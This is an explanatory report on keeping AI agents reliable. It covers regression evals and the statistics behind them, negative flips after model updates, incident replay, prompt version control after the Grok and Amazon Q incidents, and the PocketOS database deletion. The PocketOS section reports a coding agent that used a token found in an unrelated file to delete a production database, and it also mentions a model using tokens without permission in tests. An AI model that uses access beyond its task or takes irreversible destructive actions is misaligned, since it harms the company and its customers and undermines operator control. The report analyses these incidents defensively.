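| Model: Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model: Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

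The first edit removed strict rules on how the model had to write its commands. The agent then solved 312 problems, up from 189, but did worse on a fifth of the slices. The second edit renamed the command for submitting a solution and told the agent to submit only when all its work was complete. This edit looks less risky than the first, but the agent solved 29 fewer problems.

Muse and colleagues used an algorithm to group the problems into slices by how the old version had behaved, such as the share of its time spent on testing and which files it edited, rather than by subject. The algorithm favoured slices that the old version had nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A slice that had failed completely cannot get worse, so the 12 slices that got worse with the first edit probably came mostly from the minority that had been succeeding, where a decline matters most.

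Some of the 12 may also be due to chance. Half of the slices in that test had only about five cases, and any increase in failures counted as a decline. If an unchanged agent fails 5% of the cases it passed last time, a slice of five passing cases has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of looking worse. Muse and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero to reduce this variation, but that does not eliminate it. A worse result on a slice is therefore a reason to run more cases of that kind.

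CASPER is mainly for choosing which slices to test first when there is no time to run everything. It runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version, compares the logs with the old ones, and ranks the slices by risk. For all four changes, testing in that order found the declining slices sooner than testing in a random order.

### Model updates and negative flips

A model update can change any answer, including ones that were right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted such losses, called negative flips, in updates to small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In a test of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Its overall accuracy was still 2.1 points higher because it correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had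 missed.

The rate varied greatly with the task. On primary-school maths problems, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers (2.6%). Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference. The old model answered only 42% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and some of those answers must have been guesses that a new model would not reliably repeat. An agent that is already reliable at its task should lose fewer correct answers, but mishandling even 2.6% of a shop's refunds would leave many customers unhappy.

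If engineers could predict the flips, they could send risky requests to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two versions' predictions. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than an answer that stayed correct 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Over all the multiple-choice questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%. The lower range is more relevant to a live agent, because engineers can't tell in advance which of the old model's answers would have been right. On code and harder maths, the differences between versions were more often useful, though the best signal varied from update to update. Combining signals rarely helped.

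Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The last gain was three programming problems out of 164, and Sheng and Lu had picked the signals after seeing the results. The refund agent could not use most of these signals, because they depend on the model's inner workings, which commercial suppliers do not expose. Sending requests back would also require the supplier to keep the old model running. For now, the shop can find its negative flips only by running its own cases on both versions.

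In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran a small test on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts and ran each three to five times by hand on Claude's website. Functions for logins and database queries were mostly consistent across models. Tasks that required JSON, a strict format for passing data between programs, varied much more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked for only code. Most of these faults would matter little to a human reader but would stop a program that expects JSON.

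One of Sonnet 4's database functions passed every test one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect that Anthropic changed the model without announcing it. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. The website also doesn't show exactly which version of a model is running.

Their proposal is more useful than their data. They suggest that a company write down what its agent must do, group its tests by what could go wrong, and set a separate minimum for each group. An update that misses any minimum waits for a review, even if its average is high. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all JSON must be valid, and the security tests must find no violations. For the refund agent, a regression test set (cases that every new release has to pass) built this way might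 allow a few clumsy emails but no refund to the wrong customer.

Chishti and colleagues chose their minimums by intuition and say that setting them properly is an unsolved problem. Rules that allow no failures need the most runs. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has a 78% chance of completing 25 runs without a violation (0.99²⁵). It takes about 300 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 1%.

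### How many cases it takes to notice a loss

Suppose the shop runs releases 14 and 15 of the refund agent on the same 1,000 cases. Release 15 adds an instruction about damaged goods.

| | Release 15 passes | Release 15 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 14 passes | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Release 14 fails | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

The edit fixed 40 cases and broke 70, so the pass rate fell from 80% to 77%. To judge whether that could be chance, the shop can ignore the 890 cases whose result stayed the same. If the edit made no difference overall, each of the other 110 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* gives the formula:

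(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2

The test statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so the loss is very probably real. If the shop had compared the two pass rates as though they came from different sets of cases, the difference would have been 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed at the same 5% level, and the shop would have missed the loss.

Before running an eval, the shop needs to know how many cases to collect. The usual target is 80% power, which means that the test detects a real loss four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. These two choices supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formulas. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the calculation for two versions that run on the same cases. Let f be the share of cases that the edit fixes and b the share it breaks:

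N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f + b − (b − f)²] / (b − f)²

With f = 0.04 and b = 0.07, the bracket is 0.11 − 0.0009 = 0.1091, and N comes to about 950. A slightly more exact version allows for the somewhat larger variation that would occur if the edit had no net effect:

N = [1.96 × √(f + b) + 0.84 × √(f + b − (b − f)²)]² / (b − f)²

This gives 957, so the shop should collect about 960 cases. If each release runs on its own separate cases, the number depends on the two pass rates, p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77:

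n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The bracket is now 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371, so each release needs about 2,900 cases. Separate sets need more cases because one release may happen to get the easier customers. In total the shop would need about 5,900 runs, compared with 1,920 if both releases face the same customers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired comparison because it increases statistical power without adding runs. Pairing saves more here than it usually does. Across 40 comparisons from a public ranking of models, Kotawala found that it cut the required number of cases by a median factor of 2.15.

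Many evals are much smaller. With 200 cases and the same rates, the shop would detect this loss only about one time in four, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the edit is safe. Anthropic's 3% drop was a loss of this size. Even large public tests can be too small to confirm the differences people see in their scores. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too narrow to resolve at the usual target.

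These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If the shop writes 960 cases by rewording 50 complaints, it has much less evidence than 960 independent cases would provide, because an edit that breaks one version of a complaint will probably break the others. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro rose from four to six. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that held for the shop, it would need roughly three to six times as many cases, assuming that adding cases reduces the variation those standard errors leave out.

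Running each case several times, as Anthropic advises, also reduces some of the noise, and the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounts for the number of repeats. Repeats do not replace new cases, though, because they don't measure how the agent handles complaints that the shop has never tested.

A significance test also gives every failure the same weight. Most of the 70 broken cases might be emails that run too long, and one might be a refund paid twice, so somebody has to read the cases.

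### Turning an incident into a regression test

An incident is a good source for a regression test because it shows a failure that real conditions can produce. Reproducing the failure is difficult, because the model may respond differently the second time and the data the agent used, such as a customer's order, may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that records an agent's run and replays it with some of the parts replaced.

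Suppose an early release of the refund agent, which had no cap on refunds, mistook an order number for an amount and paid out $4,821 on order 4821. Chronicle would have recorded the inputs and outputs of each model call and tool call. The shop then adds a $100 cap to the refund tool. To check whether this would have prevented the payment, it replays the run up to the mistake, so the recorded model response again requests $4,821. Chronicle then stops using the recording and runs the new refund tool, connected to a test account. An assertion (a condition that must be true for the test to pass) checks that the tool refused. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. The shop can store the recording with its code and run the test after every change.

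Replaying the whole recording would not test the cap, because it would return the refund tool's old response, $4,821 paid, whether or not the new tool had a cap. Chawla and Koul compared full replay with cut-point replay on six small incidents they had built, including a mistaken refund like this one, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. Cut-point replay failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six, while full replay failed both versions.

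They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", to see which ones the tests would detect. Cut-point replay caught 51, including every one that let the recorded mistake through. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded case. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label, but the tools still blocked the action.

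The 110 show the limit of a test built from one incident. If an engineer mistypes the shop's $100 cap as $1,000, the replay still passes because the tool refuses $4,821. The shop should add cases just below, at and just above $100.

More basically, replay tests only the code around the model, because the recorded response came from the old model and the old prompt. The test can show that the refund tool now rejects a $4,821 refund, but it cannot show whether a reworded prompt or a new model would still confuse order numbers with amounts. To check that, the shop has to give the live model the same conversation many times, with tools that cannot issue real refunds. Each run costs money and may give a different result. Chawla and Koul used only simulated models, so their perfect repeatability applies to the replay and not to a real model.

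When the live model runs inside a recording, it can also get the wrong data, because Chronicle matches recorded responses by the name of the call and how many times the agent has made it. If the new model looked up order 4822 instead of 4821, the name and count would still match, and the recording would return the wrong customer's order. The replay stops if the model makes an extra call or skips one, but not if it makes two different calls in the wrong sequence.

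Engineers also have to mark each call whose result can vary, because an unmarked call runs again during the replay instead of returning its recorded result. A tool that reads the clock or a database internally may behave differently than it did on the day of the incident. Chronicle does not yet handle tools that run in parallel. The data an agent receives can include customers' names and addresses, so Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves a recording.

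## Grok and Amazon Q in 2025: prompt changes that bypassed review

An eval can catch a bad change only if someone runs it before release. In 2025, instructions that no authorised reviewer had approved reached the live version of xAI's chatbot Grok and a public release of Amazon's coding agent Q.

### Grok in February, May and July

On 14 May 2025, the version of Grok that replies publicly to posts on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, such as how much a baseball player had earned. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, the company said someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. xAI then restored the earlier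 prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The statement did not name the person, give the added text or explain how the change got past review. One of Grok's replies to a user included the claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but this is weak evidence because a model can produce such a reply from public posts without access to the company's records.

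On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, possibly because of the same edit. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt told the model to distrust "mainstream narratives" and that the model applied that instruction more widely than the editor intended. That would resemble the spillover between prompt sections that Lin and Liu measured. However, the only copy of the altered prompt came from Grok's own answers, and xAI did not confirm that the edit affected what Grok said about the Holocaust.

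xAI had been through something similar in February, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Donald Trump and Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI blamed an unapproved prompt change then too. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a since-deleted post by Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, about an employee who changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". So xAI had known for about three months that one person could change the live prompt. By May it had a review process, but employees evidently still had a way around it.

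After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a 7 July update to code upstream of the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update accidentally restored instructions that xAI had retired, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI later removed the old code. A rule requiring review of prompt edits might not have helped, because the instructions came in through a code update.

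The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. That is a long time for a company with a round-the-clock monitoring team, but the offensive posts may have started well after the update, so the team may have taken less than 16 hours to react to them.

### Amazon Q Developer in July

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, builds the extension from a public code repository. In July 2025 an outsider added code to that repository, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

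AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with the wrong scope in the build service's configuration. The token allowed the outsider to commit code to the repository. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, adds that when a user started the extension, the code ran and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), the code was meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

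AWS found that the added code had changed nothing on customers' systems, because a syntax error stopped it from working. The error was lucky, since nothing in AWS's account suggests that any of its own controls would have stopped the code between the repository and customers' computers.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It could not remove copies that customers had already installed, so it asked them to update. It also published a hash of 1.84.0 so that administrators can recognise copies of it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any edit to the file produces a different hash.

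In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS described only an attempted modification and said the issue had not affected end users. Two days later, it revised the notice to say that the malicious code had shipped with the extension. Customers who read only the first version had little reason to search their computers for the code.

### Prompt version control, step by step

Version control for prompts should ensure that the model receives exactly the instructions that reviewers approved. Suppose a support manager at the online shop wants to change the refund agent's system prompt from version 31 to version 32.

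The shop keeps the prompt as a text file in a repository, next to the tool definitions. The manager proposes the edit as a programmer would, and the repository records the author, the time and what changed. This avoids two practices that AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* warns against. One is making changes by hand in each environment, which causes the live and test systems to diverge. The other is embedding prompts in program code, where every rewording requires a full software release.

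The repository then blocks the change until a colleague approves it. This rule has to cover administrators and automated accounts too, since the outsider in Amazon's case used a build system's token. If the manager edits the text after the approval, the colleague has to approve it again. The shop also needs a fast procedure for emergencies, such as the night when OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt to reduce its flattery. It could let any two on-call employees approve an urgent edit and have the usual reviewer check it the next morning.

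Next, a build program copies the prompt into the new agent release. It should copy the exact version that the colleague approved, even if the repository contains a newer one. Only the build program has a credential that can change the live prompt. Without this restriction, people can skip review, as someone at xAI apparently did.

The build program also computes a hash of the approved text and stores it where nobody who edits prompts can change it. When the agent runs, the harness computes the hash again and compares the two. It should hash the complete instructions it is about to send to the model, because checking only the prompt file would miss text that other code adds later, as happened at xAI in July.

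The complete text includes some values that are supposed to vary, such as the date. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) replaced five kinds of varying value, including the date and the program's version number, with placeholders before comparing the instructions in successive releases of coding agents. The shop can do the same, and leave the customer's message out of the hash. Each placeholder should accept only the kind of value it stands for, because one that accepts any text could hide a new instruction.

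If the hashes differ, the harness can alert the staff or stop the agent. At the refund agent's worst-case rate of $40,000 an hour, an unapproved prompt that ran for 16 hours, as xAI's July update did, could pay out $640,000. An alert that staff acted on within half an hour would limit that to $20,000. If the harness instead checks before every model call and passes customers to a person when the hashes differ, the unapproved prompt never reaches the model. However, a harmless difference, such as an extra blank line, can then stop the service, so the build program and the harness should both standardise the spacing before hashing.

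A matching hash shows only that the prompt text is the same. After xAI removed the instructions behind the February incident, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than before. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering the model in other ways, such as further training, though a routine model update or different search results could have had the same effect. The shop relies on the exact model version in its release record and on scheduled evals to guard against such changes.

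Suppliers can also add text that the shop never sees and so cannot include in its hash. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. He had not supplied the date, but the model gave it correctly, even when he added his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently sending the model hidden text. A November 2025 comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades their safety practices, also lists prompts that xAI places before its API customers' own.

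The last step is rollback. AWS recommends automating it, testing it regularly and completing it within minutes. The shop should restore the whole agent release, because an old prompt may not fit the new tools. Paixão and colleagues found that release 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for finding the others, and that Anthropic restored the definitions a day later. A prompt written for one of those releases could refer to tools missing from the other.

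### Which steps would have stopped the incidents

xAI published few details, so some of these verdicts are judgements.

| Step | Grok, February and May | Grok, July | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt files with a history | No | No | No |
| Reviewer required for every change | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Build that deploys only approved text | Yes | Only if approval covers the complete instructions | Yes |
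| Hash check before each model call | Yes | Probably | No |
| Pinned model version | No | No | No |
| Rollback | No, but limits the damage | No, but limits the damage | No, and cannot reach installed copies |

A required reviewer would probably have stopped the May edit, because few colleagues would approve an instruction to bring up South African politics in a conversation about baseball. It is less clear that a reviewer would have stopped the February edit, since Babuschkin said the employee thought it would help, and a colleague might have agreed.

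In July, a reviewer who saw only the code update might not have noticed that it brought back old instructions. Paixão and colleagues used a better method in their study. They installed each release in a clean environment, sent it a fixed message and intercepted the request that the harness made to the model. If xAI had compared such requests before and after the update, using the kind of post that triggered the old instructions, those instructions would have shown up as added lines. The hash check should also accept only the current release. If the list of approved hashes includes every prompt ever approved, an old prompt that replaces the current one will pass.

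The hash check of the agent's standing instructions would have missed the harmful text in Amazon Q, which was in program code that called the agent as a user would. Comparing the installed extension with AWS's official release would also have missed it, since the official release contained the code. Before release, AWS needed to compare the code with what its own reviewers had approved. If the outsider's code had worked, the only remaining protection would have been limits on what the agent could delete.

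### How much text reviewers have to read

Reviewers also have a lot of text to check. Paixão and colleagues captured the first request from each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the latest releases, the requests ranged from 29,387 to 124,873 characters, and the user's message made up less than 0.1% of each.

The system prompt made up 13% of the 74,078-character request, and the definitions of Claude Code's 20 tools made up 77%. One tool's description was longer than all the instructions outside the tool definitions. It included a rule that the agent may coordinate several agents only when the user explicitly asks. A reviewer who read only changes to the system prompt would miss an edit to that rule.

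Of 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases, 544 (29%) differed in their instructions or tool definitions. The median change was small, between 0.6% and 2.0% of the text, depending on the agent. For a request the size of Claude Code's, that is about 440 to 1,480 characters, which a reviewer can read in a minute or two. But half of the editing in each agent came from five to ten releases. One release of Qwen Code added 65,282 characters of tool definitions, or roughly 11,000 words, which would take most of an hour to read. A team could let one colleague approve small edits but require a second reviewer and a wider set of evals for large ones.

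A prompt's total length is a poor sign of how much it has changed. Across the five agents, developers added 306,176 characters of instructions in whole sentences and similar segments and removed 263,685, for a net growth of 42,491. An alert that goes off when a prompt becomes much longer would miss most of these changes.

Reviewers also often lack an explanation. Paixão and colleagues used a language model to look for stated reasons in 496 sets of changes to the four agents with public code, and checked its results against human reviewers on a sample. Only 48% explained why the instructions had changed. Another 42% explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. Developers gave no reason at all for 7% of the changes they submitted for review as pull requests, compared with 38% of the other changes. Review may have prompted the explanations, or developers may skip both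 review and explanation for edits they consider minor.

The stated reasons also aren't a reliable way to spot dangerous changes. Safety was among the reasons given for only two of 24 explained changes to text about permissions and hard-to-reverse actions. The shop should therefore assign reviewers based on which lines an edit alters, so that a senior colleague reviews any edit to the refund limit, even if its author describes it as tidying up.

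Prompts for chat assistants can change more from one version to the next. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies, and those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Sonnet and Opus models, and five recent examples averaged about 3,080 words. Each new version added and removed a combined 1,300 to 1,400 words on average, so a reviewer who knows the previous version may still have a good deal to read.

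Long prompts also accumulate contradictions and outdated references. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 prompts contained instructions to give both short and thorough answers, and 85 contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Some of these pairs are probably sensible instructions for different situations. One leaked Anthropic prompt of 34,900 words named 15 models, any of which its supplier might later retire. A simple search can find such passages, but a person has to decide which ones are mistakes.

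### What published prompts let outsiders check

Publishing prompts did help outsiders notice a change at xAI. In early July 2025 the company published a prompt that told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By 8 July users were objecting to the new instructions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI published this edit itself, so a rule against unauthorised changes would not have stopped it.

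*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) connected Grok's antisemitic posts to the "politically incorrect" line in its published prompt, and Willison made a similar guess. xAI then blamed other instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published history. The public copy was incomplete, so outsiders could not check either explanation. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt edit fully explained the posts, because similar edits do not change the behavior of other companies' models as much.

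xAI updated the public repository by hand, which makes it a poor check on unauthorised edits. An employee who slips an instruction past review is unlikely to post it on GitHub. If the live system published its own prompt automatically, as Willison recommended, an edit like the one in May would appear there as soon as it went live.

The published prompts seem to have gone out of date. In November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute. On 31 May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks the repository's activity, listed the repository as inactive and last updated six months earlier. The prompts in use probably changed in that time, because in the leaked versions of Grok's prompt that Patsakis and colleagues compared, additions and removals averaged 1,940 words from one version to the next. In April 2026 Willison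 called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

xAI did publish the code and prompts of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, explains that this followed an outcry over the agent uploading users' entire folders to xAI's storage. The company released everything in a single commit, as Willison noted, so outsiders can read the prompts but cannot see how they had changed.

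Anthropic's published prompts have a better history but leave out most of the text about tools. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of them with leaked versions for the same models. The leaked versions averaged 20,215 words, more than six times the length of the published ones, and most of the extra text concerned tools. Safety rules made up about 35% of the published text but only 9% of the leaked text. These shares are rough because the program that sorted the text classified only 35 of 48 test cases correctly, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaks are accurate. However, in four of the five pairs, the leaked version contained at least three-quarters of the published wording, which suggests the leaks are at least partly genuine.

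Outsiders can check much more when the harness runs on their own computers. Paixão and colleagues captured Claude Code's requests even though Anthropic does not publish its source code. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, and Willison quoted its instruction about goblins on 28 April 2026, a day before OpenAI explained it. Nobody outside xAI can inspect the Grok bot on X in these ways, because its harness runs on xAI's servers. The refund agent's harness also runs on company servers, and the shop has a reason to keep its prompt private, because a customer who learns that claims over $100 go to a colleague can claim $99 to avoid that step.

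Regulators can ask for text that a company does not publish. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt. xAI has signed the chapter containing this commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such a report can show officials which instructions the company intended to use, but they would need records from the live system to find out about an edit made at 3:15 a.m.

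## PocketOS in April 2026: a credential that allowed more than the task needed

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its production database. The agent used a valid token, and the hosting company's API accepted the request without further checks, so the damage depended on what the token allowed.

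### How the agent deleted the database

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and databases from Railway, a cloud company. The main account of the agent's steps is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

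To do this, the agent needed a Railway token. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request containing the token and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's API did not require confirmation, and within nine seconds the database was gone, along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own earlier choice is weak evidence of the cause, although this one fits the events. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but contained nothing about requests to a hosting company. The incident is therefore a poor test of whether written instructions restrain agents.

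Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before it released Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026), published in February, describes the model as "at times overly agentic", meaning that it took risky actions without first asking the user. Anthropic did not consider this concerning. According to The American Bazaar, the model had used a GitHub token and a Slack token without permission in tests. A company that gave the model access to a developer's files therefore had reason to expect that it might use any keys it found there.

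News reports differ on the date of the deletion, but the evidence points to Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post of 25 April says it happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, and calls 23 April the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) also implies 25 April.

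### Where the founder and Railway differ

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He wrote that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token had the same unlimited access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agreed that the token allowed more than the work required but wrote that "the right scope existed".

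Each is partly right. Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, and a token for staging alone could not have deleted a production volume. But Railway's documentation describes no token limited to changing domains. If the domains belonged to the production system, Crane needed a production token, and nothing in the documentation suggests that Railway would have blocked such a token from deleting the volume.

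Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both. The latest copy he could restore, he wrote, was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He did not say which copy Railway used for the recovery, so Crane may have been right about the ordinary backups.

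Crane's first post described three months of lost bookings, which he was helping customers reconstruct from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib reports that the recovery took 30 minutes, while Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives two days. Both can be true because the 30 minutes started when Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, and the two days started with the deletion. Most of the two days therefore passed before the successful recovery began, even though Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes.

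Railway staff already knew that the API had no undo. On 13 April, a customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same request and asked for help on Railway's forum. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. PocketOS's recovery is therefore weak evidence that other customers could have counted on getting their data back.

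### Four levels of access

Railway's *Public API* describes four kinds of token:

| Token | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Automation that a team shares |
| Project | One environment, such as staging, in one project | Deployments, automation for one service |
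| OAuth | The workspaces or projects that a user selects | Apps that act for a user |

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. At Railway, the app requests viewer, member or admin access, and the user chooses which projects to share. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* says the app never gets more access than the user has, so if it requests admin access from a member, it gets member access.

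A workspace token has no such limit because it does not represent a person. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat the token as equivalent to admin access, since it reaches every project, including those the company has restricted to certain employees.

PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice clear and that "the path of least resistance" gave users too much access. The site's layout probably contributed. Users create account and workspace tokens in their account settings, where choosing "No workspace" produces an account token. They create project tokens in the project's settings, so someone who starts in the account settings may never see the narrower option.

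In December 2026, Railway's documentation still suggested account tokens for local development, which puts the most powerful credential on the computers where coding agents work. Railway's guide for AI agents describes a safer option, in which agents in an editor connect through OAuth in the browser and leave no token file on the computer. This protects a company only if nobody has left an older token there, because an agent that finds one can use it to call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did.

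### Deletion with a delay

Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but those who deleted one through the API did not. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* explains that the dashboard and the API used different deletion procedures.

Railway closed this gap within days. A `volumeDelete` request now queues the volume for deletion and keeps its data for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway also delays deleting the backups. It emails the account holder a restoration link that works until the 48 hours end, according to a forum reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026).

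Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would prevent both the outage and the data loss. But Abdelwahab points out that customers' automated deployment programs rely on the API to carry out requests immediately. A text message would leave those programs waiting for a person, whereas a delay lets them run as before.

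With the delay in place, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could probably have restored the volume the same afternoon. The delay also protects against human error, such as that of the customer who picked the wrong volume on 13 April. It does not help if nobody notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, the data may be gone before anyone is back at work on Monday. It also does not protect against an agent that empties a database with ordinary commands, because the volume itself is not deleted.

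The delay has caused some trouble for users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, repeated the same deletion several times because Railway's message reported success while the volume stayed on the list. An agent could misread that message in the same way and try a more drastic method. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a team could not recover test data by attaching the deleted volume to another service. A company should practise restoring a volume before an emergency.

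These drawbacks are minor compared with losing a database, but not every supplier offers delayed deletion. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deleting a volume on its cloud service cannot be undone.

The online shop could hold its refund agent's payments for an hour and its emails for ten minutes, so that staff could cancel mistakes that a rollback cannot reverse. Customers would wait a little longer for their money.

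### How to limit a credential

A delay limits the harm from one kind of request. Least privilege is meant to make the service refuse the request, and it requires several measures so that if one fails, another can still block it.

If the shop's website, warehouse program and refund agent all use one key, the logs can't show which of them read an order, and cancelling the key stops all three. An agent that uses an employee's login also gets all of that employee's permissions. Giving each agent its own identity helps, but only if administrators can find and cancel those identities. Until November 2026, only the creator of a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it, so a token could become hard to trace when its creator left the company. Workspace admins can now see and revoke these tokens too (Railway, *Changelog #0315*, 2026).

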